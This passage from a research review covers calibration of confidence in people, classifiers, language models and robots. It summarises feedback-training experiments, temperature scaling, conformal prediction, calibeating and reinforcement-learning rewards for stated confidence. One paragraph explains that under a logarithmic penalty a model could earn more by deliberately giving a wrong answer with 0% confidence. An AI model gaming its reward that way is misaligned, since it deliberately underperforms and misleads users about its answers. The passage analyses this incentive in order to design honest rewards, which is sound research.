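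where an α of 1 and a β of 0 mean perfect calibration, and an α below 1 means that the person's answers are too extreme. In the group that saw cautious probabilities, α rose from 0.29 to 0.55. Ignoring β, which was small, answers of 90% were right about 65% of the time at first and about 77% of the time at the end.

This improved the judgments. Because half the cells were blasts, the reliability and resolution terms imply an average Brier score of about 0.255 in the first phase, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, and about 0.223 in the last phase.

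#### Which cells deserve more certainty?

Participants could have become less extreme by moving all their answers towards 50%, or by learning which cells are hard to classify. Their resolution, which measures discrimination, improved slightly, but not credibly more than in the other groups. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 percentage points in all three groups.

In a more sensitive check that they had not planned in advance, the researchers recalibrated everyone's judgments from the first and last phases and compared how widely each set was spread. Recalibration undoes any uniform move towards 50%, so the later judgments would be more spread out only if people had become better at sorting the cells. The later judgments were slightly more spread out in all three groups, with no visible advantage for people who had seen probabilities. The participants had apparently learned the AI system's general level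 of caution but nothing about particular cells.

This experiment is strong evidence for a bias shift because it had proper comparison groups, none of which received one-sided warnings about overconfidence. The result also depends heavily on people's initial calibration. The cautious display helped novices whose answers were far too extreme, but it might have worsened the calibration of underconfident people.

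Because the AI system was nearly always right, the group that saw categories in effect got outcome feedback on 100 more items, on top of the 100 in the first phase. Their calibration did not improve. Blood cells are related items in Keren's sense, so prompt feedback on related items is not always enough to improve calibration. But the whole experiment took about an hour, so it is weak evidence about forecasters who get the same kind of feedback for years. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement lasted or carried over to another task.

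### From perception to memory

Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) made the most ambitious claim for transfer in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*. They trained people to judge their own performance on perception tasks and reported that these people also became better at judging their performance on memory tasks.

In the training task, people decided which of two images had brighter lines and rated their confidence from 1 ("very low") to 4 ("very high"). The program adjusted the brightness so that everyone got about 75% right, which kept changes in skill from affecting the results. Each person made 2,160 judgments over eight sessions. One group of 29 earned points for confidence that matched their accuracy, and a control group of 32 earned points for handling harder images. Before and after training, both groups also did a memory task, in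 which they picked the image they had seen earlier and rated their confidence on the same scale.

The first group's Brier scores improved relative to the control group's on the trained images, on a different type of image, and on the memory task. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the first group's confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones after training. This would mean that training did more than raise or lower their confidence overall, which would be encouraging for general training.

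Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022) dispute the result in *Metacognitive Improvement*. When they registered their plan for a replication, they argued that inconsistent instructions and problems with the rewards were enough to explain it. The scoring rule, for example, treated the four confidence ratings as a 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% chance of being right. But someone guessing between two images is right half the time, so "very low confidence" should not have meant 0%.

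| Rating | Average score when guessing (50% right) | Average score when 75% right |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2, low | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 3, high | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 4, very high | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Under this rule, a rating of 3 is best when the chance of being right is between 50% and 83%, and a rating of 4 is best above that. People who wanted points had to learn to avoid the bottom half of the scale. The memory task used the same scale, so avoiding the bottom half would improve their Brier scores there too, even if they knew no more about their own memory. This can explain the improvement in Brier scores. It explains the better separation of right and wrong answers less directly, although Carpenter and colleagues found that the separation improved after an earlier shift in confidence.

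In their replication, Rouy and colleagues rewarded people in every session and made the instructions consistent with the rewards. They found moderate evidence that training had no effect, and called earlier claims premature. Their result is compatible with that of Haddara and Rahnev (2022), who found that feedback on perceptual decisions reduced bias but did not change sensitivity.

Transfer from perception to memory is still possible in principle. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020) found that people whose confidence tracks their accuracy well on one kind of task tend to do so on others, though part of the ability is specific to each task. Training that improved the shared part could carry over from one task to another, but researchers have not yet found such training.

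### How far training carries

The table arranges the main results by how much the test differed from the training.

| What changed | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the particular items | Babadimas and colleagues, general knowledge | Ranges containing the truth rose from 42% to 59% |
| | *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* | Error fell from 0.063 to 0.041 after the cautious display |
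| Topic | Moore and colleagues | Overconfidence halved for people working alone |
| | Babadimas and colleagues, petroleum | No advantage over the untrained group |
| Response format | Kelly and Mandel | Gains on ranges and statements unrelated |
| Mental ability | Carpenter and colleagues | Gain on a memory task |
| | Rouy and colleagues | No training effect once rewards and instructions were corrected |

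It is well established that feedback training improves calibration on the task people trained on, at least for those who start out overconfident. Throughout their careers, weather forecasters almost always make the same kind of forecast they get feedback on.

The results for new topics conflict, as they did in the 1980 experiments. One difference is that the tournament forecasters knew what their training was for, whereas the Adelaide students received feedback on trivia and had to work out that it applied to petroleum. The tournament also had far more participants, so it could detect a change of 2 points that the Adelaide study would have missed.

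The evidence on transfer between response formats is indirect. The analysts practised both formats, so Kelly and Mandel did not test whether training on one would help with the other. They showed only that a person's progress on one did not predict progress on the other.

Transfer also depends on more than how closely the test resembles the training. If training mostly lowers confidence, it should improve calibration on any task where people are overconfident, even an unfamiliar one, and worsen it on a familiar task where they are underconfident. The analysts' two tests were both about city populations, yet their calibration improved on one and worsened on the other. Kelly and Mandel suggest varying the difficulty of the questions in both the training and the test, which would help to distinguish a general drop in confidence from better self-monitoring.

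## Calibrating machines from outcomes, 1998–2026

People seem to learn from feedback mostly to raise or lower their overall confidence. An engineer can make that kind of change to a machine directly, by comparing its predicted probabilities with past outcomes and fitting a rule that corrects the probabilities. Such rules work very well on cases like the ones used to fit them.

### Corrections fitted once

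A neural network that classifies pictures computes a score for each possible label and converts the scores into probabilities. The highest probability is its confidence. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the networks of the time were overconfident, although a smaller and older design was well calibrated. They suggest that a large network soon gets almost every training picture right and can then improve its training score only by becoming more confident.

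Their preferred remedy, temperature scaling, uses a single fitted number:

1. Set aside some labelled cases that the network did not train on.
2. Divide all the network's scores by a number *T*, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities.
3. Choose the *T* that gives the correct labels of the set-aside cases the highest probability overall.
4. Use the same *T* for every new case.

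With two possible labels, temperature scaling divides the log odds by *T*. If *T* is 2, a confidence of 99% becomes 91%, 90% becomes 75% and 60% becomes 55%. The most probable label stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each stated probability with a frequency from the set-aside cases, but never gives a higher stated probability a lower corrected one. Suppose three equal-sized groups of predictions, stated at 60%, 70% and 80%, prove right 55%, 70% and 64% of the time. The last two frequencies are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and gives both 67%.

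The table shows the effect on expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of similar confidence.

| Task | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, 100 labels | 16.5% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| Pictures, 1,000 labels | 5.5% | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| Newsgroup posts, 20 labels | 8.0% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Reuters news, 8 labels | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

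The simplest method did best because most of the error was general overconfidence, and a method that fits only one number is hard to overfit. Guo and colleagues also tried a method that fits about 10,000 numbers when there are 100 labels, and it raised the error on the first task to 25.5%.

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression both require the new cases to come from the same distribution as the set-aside ones. Guo and colleagues state this assumption, and their tests satisfied it.

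### Ranges with a chosen error rate

Conformal prediction produces ranges, or sets of possible labels, that contain the truth at a chosen rate. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes the standard version. For example, a model might predict daily high temperatures, with known errors for 99 days that it was not fitted to. The method sorts these errors by size and takes the 90th smallest, say 6°F. The range for the next day extends 6°F on either side of the prediction. If the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, it has a 90% chance of being no larger than 6°F.

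This works with any model, though a poor one will need wide ranges. It requires the days to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A change of season breaks this condition. The 90% is only an average over all cases, so the ranges may almost always contain the truth on calm days but often miss it on stormy ones.

If the mix of cases has changed but the relationship between the inputs and the outcome has not, giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones can correct the ranges. According to Gibbs and Candès, this requires knowing accurately how much more or less common each kind of case has become.

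### Adjusting after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès's own method makes no assumption about the data, but it has to receive the outcome after each prediction. It keeps a working error rate, which starts at the target, and updates it every time:

new rate = old rate + step × (target − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the truth fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. With a target of 10% and the step of 0.005 that they used, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next range. A hit raises it by 0.05 points. Nine hits cancel out one miss, so the rate can settle only if about one range in ten misses.

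They tested the method on stock-market volatility. Over rolling two-year periods, its ranges contained the true value close to 90% of the time, while a version with a fixed rate failed badly for Fannie Mae shares during the 2008 financial crisis. They plotted four stocks on which the fixed version clearly failed, but they report that the adaptive version did well on all twelve they examined.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings above, the share of misses over *n* predictions is certain to be within about 181/*n* of the target, so guaranteeing an error of no more than 2 percentage points takes some 9,000 predictions. A larger step would reduce that number but make the ranges fluctuate more, the same trade-off a person faces when keeping a running correction. Useless ranges can also satisfy the guarantee. The method gives a range that covers every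 possible value if the working rate falls below zero and an empty range if it rises above one, so a system could switch between the two and still miss 10% of the time.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives guarantees for shorter periods without advance knowledge of the size of the shift. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies the original update to world models, learned models that predict how a machine's surroundings will change.

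### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule loses this game because the opponent can make it dry whenever the rule gives rain a probability of 50% or more, and make it rain otherwise (*U-Calibration*, 2023). Every stated probability is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

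Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of weather. This holds even if an opponent chooses the weather knowing the probability of each possible forecast, but not which one the forecaster will draw.

In a fairly simple version by Foster and Hart, the forecaster might use steps of 10 percentage points and record how often it rained after each stated probability. If one of the probabilities matches its own record exactly, the forecaster states that one. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring probabilities where it has rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. Say it has rained on 46% of the "40%" days and 47% of the "50%" days. The forecaster then chooses at random, saying 40% with probability one third and 50% with probability two thirds. The average forecast and the average past frequency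 are now both 46.7%, so whether or not it rains, the calibration record can worsen only slightly.

This procedure requires no meteorology and would work just as well for stock prices or coin tosses. Prompt feedback on outcomes can therefore be enough to calibrate a machine's forecasts, at least if the machine has a complete record and a suitable rule.

Weather forecasters probably did not become calibrated this way, partly because the method is so slow. For eleven possible probabilities and 1,460 forecasts, Foster and Hart's formula guarantees only that the expected reliability term is no more than about 0.065. The Philadelphia forecasters of the 1960s, who made about that many short-range forecasts in eleven categories, had a reliability term below 0.001. The comparison is somewhat biased in their favor, because the guarantee must hold even if an opponent chooses the outcomes to defeat the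 forecaster, and weather is not chosen that way.

*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) describes the classical result that total calibration error over *T* forecasts grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. The bound on the average error per forecast therefore shrinks with the cube root of *T*, so halving it takes eight times as many forecasts. Mathematicians now know that a lower exponent is possible, and the paper is about how much lower it can be.

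### Calibeating

A forecaster who followed the randomised procedure would have to ignore everything they knew about the weather. Foster and Hart asked whether one can gain calibration without discarding that knowledge. Their "calibeating" procedure uses the expert's forecasts but replaces each stated probability with the frequency of rain on earlier days when the expert stated the same one. If it has rained on 40% of the "70%" days so far, the next 70% becomes 40%.

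In the long run, this procedure lowers the Brier score by at least the expert's reliability term, whatever the weather. It preserves how the expert sorts the days, and therefore the expert's discrimination, but like any recalibration it can't increase it.

The new forecasts may not be perfectly calibrated, though Foster and Hart also give a randomised version that is. The procedure can have a good long-run score and still make poor current forecasts. Suppose it rained on 400 of the first 1,000 days that the expert gave a 70% chance of rain, but the expert then improved and it rained on 70% of the later ones. After 100 of these later days, the procedure would still replace 70% with 43%. The guarantee holds even so, because it compares the procedure with the best fixed correction for the whole record.

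In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) ask whether these results depend on the Brier score. Other scores also reward honesty, and anyone who acts on a forecast has their own score, based on how much each mistake harms them. A forecaster who is calibrated in the long run remains so under every bounded score that rewards honesty. But a forecast can beat an expert by the amount calibeating requires on the Brier score and fail to do so on another. The simple averaging procedure avoids this problem for all scores that change smoothly enough with the forecast.

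Calibeating and the randomised procedure both depend on a continuing supply of outcomes. Without new outcomes, the averages stop updating, and calibeating becomes a fixed correction with the same weakness as temperature scaling.

### A change in the mix of objects

A machine calibrated on one mix of cases can become miscalibrated when the mix changes. Suppose a robot picks up objects and estimates its chance of success before each attempt. It succeeds with 95% of easy objects and 35% of hard ones, but it can't tell them apart, so it estimates 80% every time. If three-quarters of the objects are easy, it succeeds 80% of the time (0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 35%) and is perfectly calibrated. If it then moves to a room where only a quarter are easy, it succeeds 50% of the time but still estimates 80%.

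A second robot has the same grip but distinguishes the two kinds of object, and assigns 95% to the easy ones and 35% to the hard ones.

| | Three easy to one hard | One easy to three hard |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 50% |
| Reliability term, "80%" for everything | 0 | 0.09 |
| Brier score, "80%" for everything | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Reliability term, "95%" or "35%" | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score, "95%" or "35%" | 0.093 | 0.183 |

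The new mix does not worsen the second robot's calibration. The robot's Brier score rises only because the outcomes are harder to predict. In the first room, the two robots had different Brier scores but were equally well calibrated, so testing calibration alone could not have shown which was safe to move.

Temperature scaling in the first room would not have helped the first robot, because there was nothing to correct. The hard–easy effect in people is a milder form of the same problem.

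Outcomes from the new room would eventually correct the first robot. If its "80%" were perfectly calibrated, it would succeed five or fewer times in ten attempts only about 3% of the time, so a result that low would be good reason for suspicion. But calibeating would react slowly. After 1,000 attempts in the old room and 1,000 in the new one, it would still put the chance of success at 65%.

Discrimination protects calibration only while the success rate for each kind of object stays the same. If the gripper wears out and the rates fall to 80% and 20%, the second robot is overconfident by 15 points about both kinds of object, whatever the mix. The robot could not detect this from the objects themselves and would have to learn it from new outcomes.

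### Image classifiers under shift

Damaged or unfamiliar pictures create this second, harder problem for classifiers, because they reduce accuracy on every kind of object. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on normal data and tested them on altered versions, including pictures with 16 types of distortion at five intensities. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on normal pictures, but calibration worsened considerably as the distortion increased. On online ad-click data in which they had randomly replaced some values, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

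Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several networks that differ only in their random starting points, held up best on most tasks. Five networks gave most of the benefit. The networks presumably give similar probabilities for familiar pictures and more varied ones for strange pictures, so the average is less confident on the strange ones, as it should be. A fixed temperature can't produce this effect because it applies the same rule to every picture.

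#### What newer models changed

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent network designs were underconfident on familiar pictures, whereas earlier networks had tended to be overconfident. One of the three, ConvNeXt, had a calibration error of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016.

Distorting the pictures lowered accuracy more than confidence, as it had for older networks. At first this improved the calibration of the underconfident networks, because it partly offset their underconfidence. Temperature scaling had already removed the underconfidence from the corrected networks, so they had nothing to offset the effect of distortion. The corrected version of one network, EVA, was worse calibrated than the uncorrected version by 0.018 at the second-highest level of distortion and by 0.034 at the highest. The Oregon trainees of 1980 were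 at risk of the same reversal.

These findings do not hold for every kind of image. On four sets of medical images, how well a network was calibrated depended more on its type of architecture than on how recent it was.

#### Learning caution from unrelated pictures

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on changes that occur in practice, such as a different hospital scanner or a new location for wildlife cameras. For single models, the most effective correction was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the set-aside cases before fitting. About one texture for every ten ordinary pictures worked well. Temperature scaling with this addition did at least as well as a method designed for shift.

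The textures had nothing to do with mammograms or wildlife, so they can't have given the correction any information about the new scanner or location. Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so adding the textures must have lowered the model's confidence in all its predictions. Calibration on familiar pictures often got worse, and adding textures often harmed ensembles, which fits this explanation. Kelly and Mandel found a similar general drop in confidence among intelligence analysts.

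Roschewitz and colleagues got the best results overall from ensembles built on foundation models, which are large networks already trained on a very wide range of images. Wider training can reduce the number of unfamiliar cases, which a correction applied afterwards can't do.

A fixed correction may achieve little when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted temperature scaling, a fixed adjustment to a model's confidence, on clear satellite images and tested it on cloudy ones. For one model under moderately heavy cloud, the calibration error was 0.400 before correction and 0.403 after. Replacing the model's last layer with one based on a different statistical method roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy, but none of the three remedies tested fully solved the problem.

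### Rewarding language models for honest confidence

Developers can use outcomes to train a language model to state its confidence in words, such as "80%". *ConfTuner* (2025), for example, trains a model with a form of the Brier score applied to those words.

Other methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model gains nothing by admitting doubt. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that such training harms calibration. Its own method, RLCR, subtracts a Brier penalty:

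reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, a model that states *p* earns *p*² on average and any other confidence earns less. The model therefore gains both by answering better and by stating its chances honestly.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the penalty must have a limit. The logarithmic score also rewards honesty, but its penalty for a confident mistake is unlimited. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that has an even chance of being right and honestly reports 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would earn 0. With the Brier penalty, the honest answer would earn 0.25 on average.

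RLCR improved calibration on both the kinds of question used in training and new kinds, while accuracy remained strong. However, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models trained with RLCR kept to a few high confidence values. They rarely gave low confidence for wrong answers, so the reward had few examples of justified doubt to reinforce.

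The same paper found this problem with two other methods, including DCPO, which *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports consistently improved calibration across several models without reducing accuracy. The remedy was to teach the model a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning began. This roughly doubled the number of different values it produced for each question and improved Brier scores and discrimination.

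### Do language models transfer what they learn?

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the most detailed test of transfer. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on academic questions, school mathematics and trivia.

Researchers asked a model each training question several times and measured how often it gave its most common answer. They then calculated how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state roughly that figure as its confidence. If the model gave the same answer nine times out of ten, and such answers were right 60% of the time, its target would be about 60%.

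When Steyvers and colleagues left out the second step and trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its level of agreement with itself directly, discrimination was about the same, but the calibration error on academic questions was 0.31 instead of 0.05. The outcomes therefore improved calibration but had little effect on discrimination, which came from the model's agreement with itself. Stone and Opel had found a similar division in people.

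After GPT-4.1-mini was trained on all three subjects, its calibration error on new questions of the same kinds fell from 0.61 to 0.04 for academic questions, from 0.75 to 0.06 for mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.08 for trivia. Its accuracy hardly changed.

The researchers then tested it on three unfamiliar sets of questions. They also trained a version on a different task, choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, and another version on both tasks. The table shows how well each version stated its confidence in single answers. Discrimination is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 means no discrimination.

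| Measure and questions | Before training | Trained to state confidence | Trained to compare questions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, common misconceptions | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Calibration error, medicine | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error, law | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Discrimination, common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
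| Discrimination, medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Discrimination, law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training the model to state its confidence carried over only partly to the new subjects. Discrimination improved on all three, which a uniform drop in confidence could not have achieved. In this respect the model did better than most people in training experiments. But the average calibration error fell by only 0.03, compared with 0.57 on familiar subjects, and it rose on common misconceptions.

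There are two plausible reasons for that rise. The model was grossly overconfident on the training subjects, so it may have learned to lower its confidence too much on questions where it had been fairly well calibrated. Or it may share popular misconceptions and give the same wrong answer every time, which would make agreement among its answers a worse sign of being right than it was in training. The calibration error doesn't show whether the model ended up overconfident or underconfident, so it isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

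Transfer between response formats mostly failed. Learning to compare questions did not improve the model's stated confidence in single answers, or vice versa. This is a more direct test than Kelly and Mandel's. The failure is surprising because a model that can assign 90% confidence to one answer and 60% to another has the information it needs to compare them.

Training on both tasks gave the best results for GPT-4.1-mini on medicine and law. It also improved Llama's stated confidence, but Llama's comparisons were slightly worse than after training on comparisons alone, with discrimination of 0.66 instead of 0.69. Both models were well behind the strongest systems by late 2026, and two models are too few to show whether wider training generally overcomes the problem.

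## Robots that predict their own failures, 2016–2026

A robot's self-assessment is its estimate of the chance that it will succeed, or is succeeding, at a task. Some robots make this estimate before they move. For example, *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) showed people a robot that estimated a 60% chance of putting a Coke can into a basket and had succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts at a similar task. Others estimate their risk of failure while attempting the task, or predict when they will need a person's help.

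The feedback can be the result of a finished task, a fault that the robot's sensors detect, or a person's reaction. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) distinguishes approval, disapproval, an override and no feedback. Most of the studies below use outcome feedback, labeling each attempt a success or a failure.

### Early systems

*Introspective Perception* (2016) proposed that robots learn to predict the failures of their vision systems directly from raw sensor data, and argued that this worked better than relying on a classifier's own uncertainty. Serious navigation failures are too rare for a robot to learn to predict them from images alone. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) therefore used a system that predicted errors in the robot's depth perception from its images, then predicted navigation failures from those errors.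 *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) reported that introspective perception reduced failures associated with perception errors.

A robot's self-assessment can also help the people who work with it. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) found fewer task failures when the robot reported its self-assessment in advance. The researchers warned that in longer or more complex tasks, such a report can quickly become outdated and lead a person to push the robot beyond its abilities.

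### Where the confidence comes from

Most recent work concerns learned policies, which are programs that choose a robot's movements. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", into motor commands. Researchers often test these models in LIBERO, a simulator that groups household tasks into suites of ten.

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) covers 22 combinations of model and task suite, with 500 simulated attempts for each. The models choose each part of a movement from a list of options and give every option a probability. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen options and used the average as the confidence that the whole task would succeed. Where they tracked this confidence over time, its calibration improved until about halfway through the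 task, then levelled off or got worse. A robot that has knocked over a wine bottle may still give its next movement a high probability, although it can no longer complete the task.

In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) give another reason why such probabilities can mislead. When a robot arm moves without holding anything, it does not matter whether the gripper is open. If the people who demonstrated the task opened and closed it at random, the model will split its probability between open and closed, even though it is no more likely to fail. They conclude that calibration requires labelled outcomes.

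*SAFE* (2025) introduced a failure detector that uses the policy's internal activity instead. As Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) explain in *SAFECAST*, a small network converts this activity into a risk score at each step, and the detector raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using data from successful attempts.

Each attempt is labeled a success or failure only when it ends, so researchers also have to choose the detector's training targets for earlier moments. In *ReAP* (2026), the target stays at 0 throughout a successful attempt and rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed one. The target is 0.5 halfway through every failed attempt, so these scores indicate risk but are not probabilities of failure. *π\*0.6* (2025) trains a network to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large negative value for failed attempts.

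The human experiments suggest four predictions about robots. A little feedback should remove most overall bias, but correcting bias should not improve discrimination. A change in difficulty should bring miscalibration back, and gains should extend only to tasks similar to the trained one. These are inferences from the human findings, and the robotics researchers do not make them.

### A little feedback removes most overall bias

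*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods of estimating confidence for π0.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) model. In each of three LIBERO suites, the researchers used 50 simulated attempts for calibration and 450 for testing. The simplest method used the success rate in the 50 calibration attempts as its confidence for every test attempt. Its calibration error was 0.017, the lowest of the four.

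This result looks somewhat better than it should because the researchers chose the 50 attempts to contain about the same share of failures as the full set. If a robot succeeds 90% of the time, its success rate in 50 randomly chosen attempts has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Even so, a few dozen attempts are enough to estimate a robot's average success rate fairly well.

Confidence is harder to correct when it varies from one attempt to the next. Zollo and Zemel corrected it with Platt scaling, which fits one number to stretch or compress the confidence and another to shift it up or down. They fitted the correction on 100 attempts and tested it on 400, repeating this for 1,000 random splits. Some of their models choose each part of a movement separately, such as the gripper position or wrist rotation, and calibration error differed between parts by up to a factor of two. Correcting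 each part separately worked better than a single correction, lowering the error by almost 20% in some cases.

Developers can also describe a model's past performance to it in words. The planning instructions in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) refer to the measured success rate and include a warning not to "anchor on 0.8" when estimating the chance of success. The warning resembles a trainer's advice to forecasters to avoid extreme probabilities.

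The evidence from real robots is weaker. Huang and colleagues tested their own method on 151 attempts by a robot arm. The last column of the table shows the Brier score from always forecasting the task's actual success rate, a rate nobody could have known exactly in advance.

| Task | Successes | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.10 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
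| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.05 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.16 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The robot's confidence did not beat the constant forecast on any task. The calibration errors are hard to interpret because there were so few attempts. If the towel attempts had been spread evenly over ten confidence levels near 50%, even a perfectly calibrated robot would have had an average error of about 0.18 by chance.

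Zollo and Zemel fitted their corrections to a calibration set of one size, as did Huang and colleagues, so neither study shows how quickly bias disappears as outcomes accumulate. A direct test would measure calibration after, say, 5, 10, 20 and 50 outcomes.

To limit false alarms to 10% with standard conformal prediction, a robot needs at least nine successful attempts to set its alarm threshold. With fewer, the chance that the next successful attempt has the highest risk score is more than one in ten. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) had only five calibration attempts for each real-robot test, so they had to set the false-alarm target at 50%.

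### Correcting bias does not improve discrimination

The second prediction must hold mathematically for corrections like Platt scaling, because they keep the robot's attempts in the same order of risk. The simulated results from Huang and colleagues show that good calibration can mean little. Discrimination in this table is the chance that a failed attempt gets lower confidence than a successful one, so guessing scores 0.5.

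| Source of confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate in 50 attempts | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression on the model's internal activity | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.73 |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.88 |

One method estimates how often successful demonstrations contained a situation like the current one. It attaches a random string of +1s and −1s to every moment of the demonstrations and trains a small network to predict the strings. If a situation occurs *n* times, the best prediction is the average of its *n* strings, and the mean square of that average's entries is about 1/*n*. Large outputs therefore indicate unfamiliar situations. Platt scaling then converts the output into a probability of success.

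The discrimination score of 0.88 may be too high. The researchers read the confidence halfway through each attempt, but they treated successful attempts as ending at the moment of success. Failed attempts in LIBERO usually run until the time limit, so the method probably saw more steps of failed attempts than of successful ones. It also used the highest risk score so far, which cannot fall as an attempt goes on.

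The estimates made before the robot moved avoid this problem, but they were much less impressive. For π0.5, their average Brier score was 0.082, slightly worse than the score of about 0.079 from simply forecasting each suite's success rate. These estimates contained hardly any useful information about individual attempts.

Zollo and Zemel's method, which averages confidence over several rewordings of the instruction, had a similar weakness. When Huang and colleagues tried it during another model's attempts, its calibration error was only 0.028, compared with 0.119 for their own method. But its Brier score was 0.165, barely better than the 0.167 from forecasting each suite's success rate for every attempt in that suite.

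#### Outcomes can teach more than a correction

Jadhav and colleagues used outcomes to improve discrimination itself. Their monitor is a small network that reads a VLA model's internal activity. After each attempt, a formula recalculates the 130 weights in the network's last layer from all the outcomes so far. The formula also pulls the weights towards their original values, so a few outcomes can't change them much.

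The researchers replayed 434 recorded attempts by real robot arms controlled by four VLA models. Each sequence began with one task and switched without warning to another task or another version of the policy. The table shows post-switch discrimination between failed and successful attempts at the same task.

| VLA model | Attempts | Monitor never updated | Monitor retrained from scratch at the switch | Monitor updated after every attempt |
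|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 75 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| π0.5 | 120 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| π0 | 149 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 90 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Average | | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Updating made no difference in the first ten attempts after a switch, when both monitors scored 0.53. By attempts 21 to 30, the updated monitor scored 0.71 and the fixed one 0.51. In simulation, updating improved discrimination on four of five test suites, but only by 0.02 to 0.05.

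Jadhav and colleagues compared risk scores only up to the length of the shortest recorded attempt at each task, which makes these comparisons fairer to the monitors than a reading at the halfway point. Without this limit, elapsed time alone would have identified every failure in one simulated suite, with false alarms on only 10% of successful attempts.

The outcomes helped because the formula could use them to change the weight of each internal signal, in effect learning which signals went with failure on the new task. Outcome feedback had a similar effect on people in difficult perceptual tasks. Before the switch, however, the updated monitor did worse than the fixed one, averaging 0.56 compared with 0.62, which Jadhav and colleagues attribute to noise from the small number of outcomes.

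Wider training can also improve discrimination. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), additional training raised a world model's discrimination from 0.63 to 0.84 on 225 recorded attempts to open or close drawers and doors. A different kind of training, focused on grasping, made the model's predictions more sensitive to changed actions, but the robot then opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts instead of 28.

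### A change in difficulty brings miscalibration back

Before any correction, Zollo and Zemel found something like the hard–easy effect in two of the four model families they studied. OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be worse calibrated on task suites where they failed more often, while UniVLA and NORA showed no clear pattern. The researchers used a separately trained version of each model for each suite, so they did not test what happens when one calibrated robot moves from easy tasks to hard ones.

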